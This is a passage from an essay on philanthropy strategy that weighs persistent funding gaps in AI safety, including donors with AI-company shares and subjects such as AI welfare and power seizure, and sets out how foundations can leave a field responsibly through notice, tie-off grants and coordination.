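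Coefficient has an interest in making the claim because it gains influence over more money when donors come to it for advice. It advises more than 20 donors to AI safety and invites anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Its essay does not list the grants behind the estimate or explain how staff scored them. But by making the claim, Coefficient also admits that its main donor passes over grants that are better than some it funds, which makes it less likely that Coefficient invented the claim.

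Some outside evidence supports this. The recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that groups Good Ventures would not support could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. In the fund's latest round, these groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high to get a grant. The fund gave out $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, because it found so many good applicants. This was also a rough guess from somebody urging people to donate, but it came from a different funder and overlaps with Coefficient's range.

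Even if the estimate was right in 2025, a fairly small sum could eliminate the advantage. If returns are logarithmic, a niche where the next dollar does three times as much good loses its advantage once its spending triples. If direct advocacy had $20 million a year, as the Center for AI Policy's former employee guessed, another $40 million would be enough. Safety groups spent slightly more than that on the midterms alone. The advantage may remain, because elections and lobbying are separate niches and the approaching legislation may have made both more valuable. But a donor should not rely on an estimate made before that spending.

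The advantage of funding groups that received none of the new money may have grown. If Coefficient's safety giving rises from $400 million to $1 billion and its opportunities stay the same, its next dollar will do 40% as much good as before. A grant to a neglected group that did three times as much good per dollar as Coefficient's marginal grant in 2025 would do 7.5 times as much in 2026. Coefficient's staff say returns have not fallen like this. If they are right, the ratio would have changed much less.

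A donor can check the claim without relying on anyone's scores. The donor could ask Coefficient for ten grants that Good Ventures declined, fund five at random and track the rest. If other donors quickly fund the other five, those groups were good but did not need this donor's money. If nobody does, the donor could compare what the two sets of groups achieve over the following years.

### Subjects outside standard safety research

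William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thinks the largest gaps are in subjects that AI safety mostly leaves out. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he argues that the movement should help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Four of his subjects are:

- the welfare of AI systems, including whether they can suffer and what people would owe them if so;
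- the use of AI to seize power, for example by a leader who no longer needs soldiers' or officials' cooperation;
- the gradual loss of human influence, as people hand over more and more decisions until institutions no longer need them;
- damage to public reasoning, for example from AI systems that are very good at persuasion.

MacAskill believes such subjects together matter at least as much as keeping AI systems under control and preventing engineered pandemics. He judges their neglect mainly by how few people work on them, rather than by how little funding they receive. People entering technical safety can apply to MATS and other fellowships, and some employers pay new researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. Someone who wants to work on AI-enabled coups has almost no such options. He concludes that someone who made one of these subjects more concrete could do more good than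 an additional technical safety researcher.

The three-funder test gives a mixed result because governments and companies have lasting reasons to avoid some of this work, while foundations have less reason to avoid it. A government might not welcome research on how leaders could use AI to hold on to power, and a company that found its models could suffer might have to change how it uses them. Some foundations may find AI welfare embarrassing, but the main obstacle for foundations is a shortage of organisations to fund, which they could fix by paying people to start some.

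MacAskill himself warns that these subjects can absorb far less money than AI safety. He expects a period in which a few people do early research and build organisations, while most others who are interested work elsewhere and wait. He compares this to work on AI takeover risk and biosecurity around 2014, shortly before Open Philanthropy began to fund biosecurity. If he is right, these subjects suit a small funder that can support a few researchers now better than a large one that needs to spend $50 million this year.

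Others reply that preventing AI takeover should still come first, because little of the other work would matter if AI systems took control. MacAskill concedes that his main arguments look weak to anyone who thinks takeover is very likely, though he says some people who worry about takeover more than he does agree with him to varying degrees.

The reply is stronger the more likely takeover is. Suppose preventing takeover is ten times as important as the other subjects but receives a hundred times as much money. If both are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the other subjects. If takeover would wipe out all of that good, this figure must be multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. At a 50% chance of takeover, the next dollar still does five times as much good in the other subjects, and the advantage disappears only at 90%. So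 the reply is decisive only for people who are close to certain of takeover, or who think the difference in funding is much smaller than in this example.

MacAskill's own caution is a stronger objection. If a lack of people and organisations makes the other subjects a tenth as tractable, their advantage disappears even if there is no risk of takeover. This favours small grants that make the subjects more tractable, such as fellowships and early research, until there is more to fund.

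### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The largest new donors are OpenAI's foundation and the people who built Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president. Some people in the field worry that donors who made their money from AI companies will fund technical research, which helps the companies, and avoid funding work on restrictions, which could hurt them.

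Funders who hold AI shares can be biased against regulation without being greedy. If a foundation planned to give away $1 billion in AI shares and a new law cut their value by 10%, it would have $100 million less for malaria nets or safety research. Its staff could sincerely count that as a cost of the law and oppose it for the sake of their grantees. Companies may also add to the bias by hiring people who already believe that AI developers can regulate themselves, and who later become donors.

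In 2026, Anthropic and its staff paid for much of the campaign for stronger rules, which contradicts the simplest version of the worry. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Curi also reports that some OpenAI staff donated to candidates who favour regulation. One OpenAI shareholder said an appeal for AI safety had led them to sell an extra $200,000 of shares so they could give the money away quickly.

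A narrower, stronger version of this concern is that donors with AI shares may support rules their company can live with, such as mandatory testing, and neglect rules that would stop it from building its next model. Gage notes that the industry's political network thinks regulation protects established companies from new rivals. If so, Anthropic could support safety testing and also benefit from it commercially.

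Groups that want to halt AI development are short of money, which fits this narrower worry. Tax law cannot fully explain the shortage, because some of these groups, such as PauseAI US, are charities that foundations may support. One donor who follows them closely said that nearly all of them lacked money, whatever their tax status, because most large funders avoid them. But funders may think that a halt is impossible or unwise, or fear that a clumsy campaign would turn one political party against AI safety, and donors without AI shares could avoid the groups for the same reasons. Most large funders also declined to support the Center for AI Policy, which wanted strict licensing, but several people familiar with AI safety funding blamed the group's own mistakes more than any general hostility to advocacy.

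Comparing grants from donors who own AI stock with grants from similar donors who do not would help to separate these explanations. If both groups give about the same proportion of their grants to campaigns for strict limits, owning stock is probably not the reason. Until someone makes this comparison, the conflict of interest is a good reason to want other donors for such campaigns, but weak evidence that owning stock has changed anyone's grants.

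### How strong the evidence is for each gap

The table ranks the gaps by how strong the evidence is that they will persist, not by how much good a grant to each would do.

| Rank | Gap | Evidence that it will last | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lobbying for rules that every AI company would find costly | Strong on the cause: tax law deters foundations, and matching and donor-advised funds steer new wealth elsewhere | Unions, consumer groups, individuals selling shares |
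| 2 | Scrutiny funded by donors without ties to AI companies | Fairly strong: most of the new money comes from AI shares or people close to the companies | Public funding for audits, donors from other industries |
| 3 | Policy groups outside the US | Moderate: two funders reported it, but in 2025 | Local donors |
| 4 | Conservative policy groups | Moderate: the reason persists, but $15 million has arrived | Conservative donors with no link to Anthropic |
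| 5 | AI welfare, seizure of power, loss of influence and public reasoning | Weak: there is little funding data, and the main obstacle is a lack of organisations | Any large foundation willing to start some |
| 6 | Election campaigns for AI safeguards | Very weak: safety groups outspent their opponents in 2026 | Already largely filled |

The top two rankings are based on rules and ownership that anyone can check, while the middle two are based mostly on funders' statements about their own field. The fifth area could move up quickly if someone published how much money its subjects receive and which good proposals failed to find funding. The gap in the last area could reopen before the 2028 elections, because the safety side relies heavily on Anthropic and its staff, and Leading the Future still has more than $20 million to spend.

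## How to leave without undoing the work

How a foundation leaves a field affects when it should leave. Suppose its money would do 5 more units of good a year in another cause. If it stops all its grants at once, the old field loses 20 units to abandoned projects and scattered staff, and the foundation needs four years to make up the loss. Suppose that halving its grants for two years before stopping would reduce the loss to 5 units. The foundation would gain only 2.5 units a year during those two years, but that would be enough to make up the smaller loss. If the new cause would remain the better one for only three years, leaving abruptly would do 5 units less good than staying, while leaving gradually would do 5 units more.

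A foundation that can leave carefully therefore has reason to go sooner, but it must start preparing well before it wants the money back.

### What studies of exits have found

*Exiting Responsibly*, a 2011 study funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, argues that a planned exit can preserve more of what past grants achieved. It says foundations leave fields with little notice and unclear reasons, a practice it calls "disconcertingly common". Kibbe (2017), who cites the study in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, interviewed 19 people about more than a dozen exits and called the existing literature "painfully thin".

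In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Bell, Teleki and Vazquez built a framework from earlier literature, focus groups, interviews and their own experience. They advise funders to think about leaving when they enter a cause, make a flexible exit plan, communicate often, treat grantees fairly, help them keep going after the funding ends, prepare their own staff and share what they learn. The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested which parts matter most.

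The 2019 survey by Behrens and Gordillo asked both funders and grantees about exits, and their answers barely overlap.

| | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation helped build grantees' capacity | 64% | 6% |
| Grantees helped shape the exit plan | Nearly 90% of those with a plan | 0% |
| The foundation had a well-developed plan | 100% | 39% |
| Grantees depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |
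| Usual notice | Two to three years | One year or less |

The nonprofits were not necessarily grantees of the foundations in the survey, so both groups could be accurately describing different exits. Only 15 foundations and 18 nonprofits, at most, answered these questions, and the 6% is a single nonprofit. Foundations that had thought hard about exits and nonprofits with a grievance may also have been more willing to reply. Still, a foundation that believes it gave ample warning should check whether its grantees agree.

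Evidence on what happens after an exit is weaker still. Nearly 80% of the nonprofits said that losing the funding had harmed their work, but the survey did not track which ones recovered. Every foundation said its plan had prepared it to leave, but many offered no evidence beyond having a plan. Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health, a network of health funders, that the field rarely returns to measure the longer-term effects.

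Funders also paid for most of this research. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which was preparing to spend all its money and close, employed Kibbe and commissioned the 2019 survey. It also published *210 Goodbyes* (Norris, 2018), an essay by a consultant who had worked on about 210 final grants. The advice in these works is mostly experienced people's judgement about what went wrong, which is useful but cannot show how much good a longer notice period or a larger final grant does.

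### Whether the field can stand

A foundation needs to know what would stop working without it before it sets an exit date. In more than half of Kibbe's cases, the funder had led its field, often creating organisations or bringing them together. One funder said its prominence had made it harder to attract other funders. Another realised only in hindsight that its grantees had nobody to organise their joint meetings.

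A field is more likely to survive a foundation's exit if its main groups have several funders and already work together without the foundation's prompting. It also helps if the work was part of their mission before the foundation offered to pay for it, because groups that stretched to qualify for a grant may drop the work afterwards. A foundation can test some of this simply by declining to organise next year's conference and seeing whether anyone else does. This can reveal dependence on the foundation that a survey of grantees might miss.

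Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman (2017) interviewed 30 people, mostly leaders at 17 foundations, for *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives*. Only a handful had completed an exit from a local initiative. Several interviewees advised getting an independent assessment of progress, because grantees and foundation staff both tend to describe it favourably in the hope that support will continue.

The assessment should cover laws and politics as well as budgets. GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013), a guide for funders, describes small-loan schemes that became private banks after their donors left, and were more corrupt and less accessible as a result, because nobody had closed the legal loopholes. It also warns that domestic money for human rights work or independent media can disappear when the political mood changes, even in a healthy economy.

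An organisation can close without the field losing much. A former regional director told GrantCraft that people who move on may spread what they have learned more effectively than a surviving institution would. A foundation should therefore estimate how many skilled people will stay in the field, as well as how many of its grantees will stay open.

### Notice and end dates

Foundations often give unclear notice because they have not agreed internally on when to leave. In one of Kibbe's cases, the board had approved an initiative for five years while the staff believed it would last ten. The board declined to renew it, and only two of the ten grantees could continue the work as planned. The Hewlett Foundation had a similar problem with its nuclear security work, which began with an exploratory grant in 2007 and grew into a $24.7 million initiative. The Foundation Review's *Exit Strategies*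 (2017) reports that Hewlett's staff, grantees and co-funders were all unsure when the initiative would end, which left many of them disappointed when it ended in 2015.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending* lists questions for staff who are closing a programme, to try to prevent confusion. They cover the date of the last grant, the date when the last legal commitment expires, the amount for each year and the risks to grantees and partners.

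Deciding when to tell grantees about an exit is harder. Bell and colleagues note that an early warning can cause needless stress, while a late one leaves too little time to plan. Grantees told Kibbe that they would rather hear early, even if the foundation had not yet decided. An official of the Mott Foundation told Cao Yu and colleagues that a funder may say "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but should never say "maybe", because it gives grantees hope.

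Once employees know that most of their salaries will end in three years, the best may leave in the first year, a risk of early notice that these studies barely discuss. A written commitment to pay until a stated date reduces that risk, so a foundation should announce its remaining funding at the same time as its exit.

Co-funders also need to know why the funder is leaving, so that they do not assume the grantees were failing.

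The foundation should also stagger its end dates. If twelve grantees lose their funding in the same December, they will spend that year competing for the same few donors. Ending funding for four each year lets the foundation watch how the first four manage and adjust its plans for the others. It makes sense to start with the grantees that other funders most want to support and finish with those that have no other funder to turn to. Skillman, a Detroit foundation, took a related approach by reducing its grants over three years and giving more to the organisations the exit would hurt most.

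### Tie-off grants

A *tie-off grant* is a final grant meant to support a grantee through the loss of a funder. Suppose one foundation supplies 80% of a research group's $1 million budget. The foundation can stop at once, or pay $600,000, $400,000 and $200,000 over three more years. Assume the group raises an extra $100,000 from other sources each year in either case.

| | Budget after an abrupt end | Budget with tie-off grants |
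|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Year 1 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Year 2 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Year 3 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Year 4 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The group ends up the same size either way, so the $1.2 million in tie-off grants pays for a more gradual decline. With the grants, the group shrinks by about a tenth of its original size each year and can choose which projects to finish, whereas without them it loses 70% of its budget in a year and then has to rebuild with new people. That rebuilding would probably take longer than the table assumes, because donors hesitate to fund a group that has just dismissed most of its staff.

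Even with the grants, the group loses 40% of its budget. To stay at $1 million, it would have to raise its other income from $200,000 to $1 million in four years, which few groups could do. The foundation and the director should therefore plan for a smaller organisation and agree on what it will stop doing, rather than delay that decision in the hope of replacing all the lost money.

If the foundation had supplied only 8% of the budget, a year's notice might have been enough. Tie-off money should therefore go mainly to the grantees that depend most on the foundation, which should judge dependence from their accounts rather than from what they say. Nearly 70% of the nonprofits in the 2019 survey denied that they had depended on the foundation, but most of the nonprofits that denied it still had to change their programmes or organisation when the foundation left.

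Kibbe found that funders and grantees were happiest with generous final grants that grantees could spend as they liked. But nonprofits find this kind of money the hardest to replace, and some spend all of it on services and none on preparing for the funding to end. To address this, Skillman gave grantees extra money specifically for planning, fundraising and similar needs.

Hiring a fundraising consultant for a grantee as the funder leaves seldom works. Funders told Kibbe that this help had produced poor results, especially for groups the foundation had created itself. A few months of advice will not find a new funder for a group that has depended on one for ten years. One foundation had more success bringing new donors to the work directly.

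Funders have to find the money for tie-off grants. One large foundation in Kibbe's study cut every unit's budget by 25% and put the savings into a transition fund. Staff could apply to the fund on behalf of grantees they were about to leave. The foundation could therefore see the cost of leaving before it had promised the money to new causes.

### When two main funders leave at once

Suppose the research group gets 40% of its budget from each of two foundations. Each foundation may think it can leave safely because the other 60% comes from elsewhere. If both leave in the same year, the group loses 80% of its budget, as in the earlier example.

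Candid's *The Double Whammy* describes a grantmaker who, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, was worried about the finances of groups she had helped to start. Then one of the few major funders in her field announced that it would soon close. She feared that each remaining funder would respond by giving $50,000 or $100,000 to many organisations, leaving all of them too poor to do anything except raise money.

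She and colleagues from four or five other foundations hired a consultant to map the field and recommend a response. They then invited leaders from a wide range of grantees to discuss the findings, including the possibility of mergers. One important participant hated the idea but accepted that it was necessary. The account doesn't record how many groups merged or how they fared afterwards. It shows why funders need to coordinate, since a grant that seems helpful on its own can keep too many weak organisations running.

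For *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues interviewed 47 people with experience at 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation. They warn that several exits around the same time can be devastating for grantees, and they advise departing funders to coordinate with those who remain. To coordinate, funders have to share likely end dates before their boards have made final decisions, which many foundations dislike doing. One funder must also agree to leave last, and that funder faces the most pressure to stay. Funders can share that burden by paying into a joint tie-off fund before any of them leaves.

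Coordination is hardest when the same event forces all the funders out. A stock market crash can shrink several endowments in a month, and AI safety funders whose money comes from the same few companies are especially exposed. They would need to agree before a downturn on which grantees to protect.

Funders can also weaken a field by leaving one after another, even years apart. Hewlett had already left nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave too. According to MacArthur, it had given the field roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020 and planned about $30 million in closing grants over three years. This reduced its average giving from about $17 million a year to $10 million before it stopped. Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new funders.

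Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees praised MacArthur's staff for guiding them through the closure of its programmes and helping them find other money. Grantees also said that the nuclear field had the most acute problems afterwards, because it had so few other funders. The staff's help and three years of closing grants could ease the exit, but they couldn't provide a new funder to replace MacArthur.

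### What to leave behind

A departing foundation knows things that its successors will have to relearn unless it passes them on. In *What Grantees Wish Grantmakers Knew about Exiting*, grantees told Candid that a public report on what a grant achieved helps them approach new funders. Such reports can easily turn into advertising, and one ocean funder called some exit evaluations "puff pieces". A ministry taking over a programme would learn more from a frank private file on which projects failed, what the work really cost and which promising applicants the foundation had turned down.

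Programme staff keep much of this knowledge in their heads. More than half of the nonprofits in the 2019 survey saw their contacts at the foundation change during the exit, and many said the new contacts gave them inconsistent messages. Keeping the same officer until the last grant ends would help, though funders told GrantCraft that the person who built a relationship is often too attached to end it. The foundation can keep that officer as the grantees' contact and have a colleague decide the final grants.

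After the last tie-off grant, the foundation can keep a small presence to monitor the field, as Sloan could in biosecurity, or fund the kind of advocacy that Open Society later funded in Romania. Before it leaves, it should write down which events would make it consider resuming large-scale funding.

MacArthur's exit from nuclear security shows how much the wording of those triggers matters. The foundation left because its board saw "no longer a line of sight" to its goal of eliminating stockpiles of weapons-usable material by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Kalionzes and Schlater recount in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, during the closing grants, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. MacArthur's programme still ended in 2024. The war made the original goal harder to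 reach, so a trigger based on that goal would have supported leaving, while one based on the danger of nuclear war would have called for reconsidering the exit.

A useful trigger is an event the foundation can detect quickly and respond to. For a clinic network, it might be a one-third fall in the money the ministry actually pays out, or the closure of the last group that checks the ministry's work. The trigger should lead to a prompt review rather than an automatic return, and the foundation should keep some money uncommitted so it can act on the findings.

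Announcing such triggers could give a finance minister less reason to protect clinic funding. The foundation can reduce this risk by promising to return only with money for advocacy or emergency supplies, and never to pay for what the ministry's budget should cover.

### The case against planning for exit

Mark Kramer, a consultant to foundations, argued in *Grant Makers Must Stop Looking for an 'Exit Strategy'* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2005) that funders had borrowed the idea of an exit strategy from venture capital, where it makes sense because investors need their money back. Donors, who don't need their money back, usually use the term to mean that a project should eventually pay for itself. Most projects never will, because most philanthropy meets immediate needs for people who cannot pay.

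Endowments could keep nonprofits running permanently, but Kramer estimated that endowing every American nonprofit would cost about $20 trillion, or 40 times the assets of all US foundations at the time. An endowment also would not keep an organisation useful. He preferred to look for lasting results, such as a foot-operated irrigation pump that a farmer can keep using whatever happens to the charity that made it.

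Some of the ocean funders questioned whether foundations should leave at all. They argued that treating exit as inevitable reinforces funders' power over grantees, who have little say in the decision, and that donors should prioritize long-term support.

Another ocean funder replied that there is too much to do for a foundation to commit itself to a few places forever. A foundation that has $10 million a year to spend and adds a permanent $1 million commitment each year will have no money for new grants after ten years. It will keep funding the grantees that came first, even if better uses for the money have appeared since.

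Kramer's argument works well against funders who demand that a needle exchange or a watchdog group become self-sufficient, but not against a funder who plans its own notice periods and tie-off grants, which require only that the funder be honest about how long it will pay. If good work needs continuing support, a funder can leave with a clear conscience only when somebody else has begun to provide it. This is more likely in a field that government and industry have entered than in most others, although their money may still not reach the specific work the foundation is leaving.

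Nearly all of Kibbe's interviewees advised funders to plan their exit when they enter a field, but virtually none of the funders had done so. The California Health Care Foundation tells some grantees at the start that it is a seed funder and expects to stay for five to ten years. Grantees can plan around that, and the foundation can still stay longer if nobody has replaced it. A fixed end date would be worse, because nobody can know in the first year whether a government will take over by the tenth.
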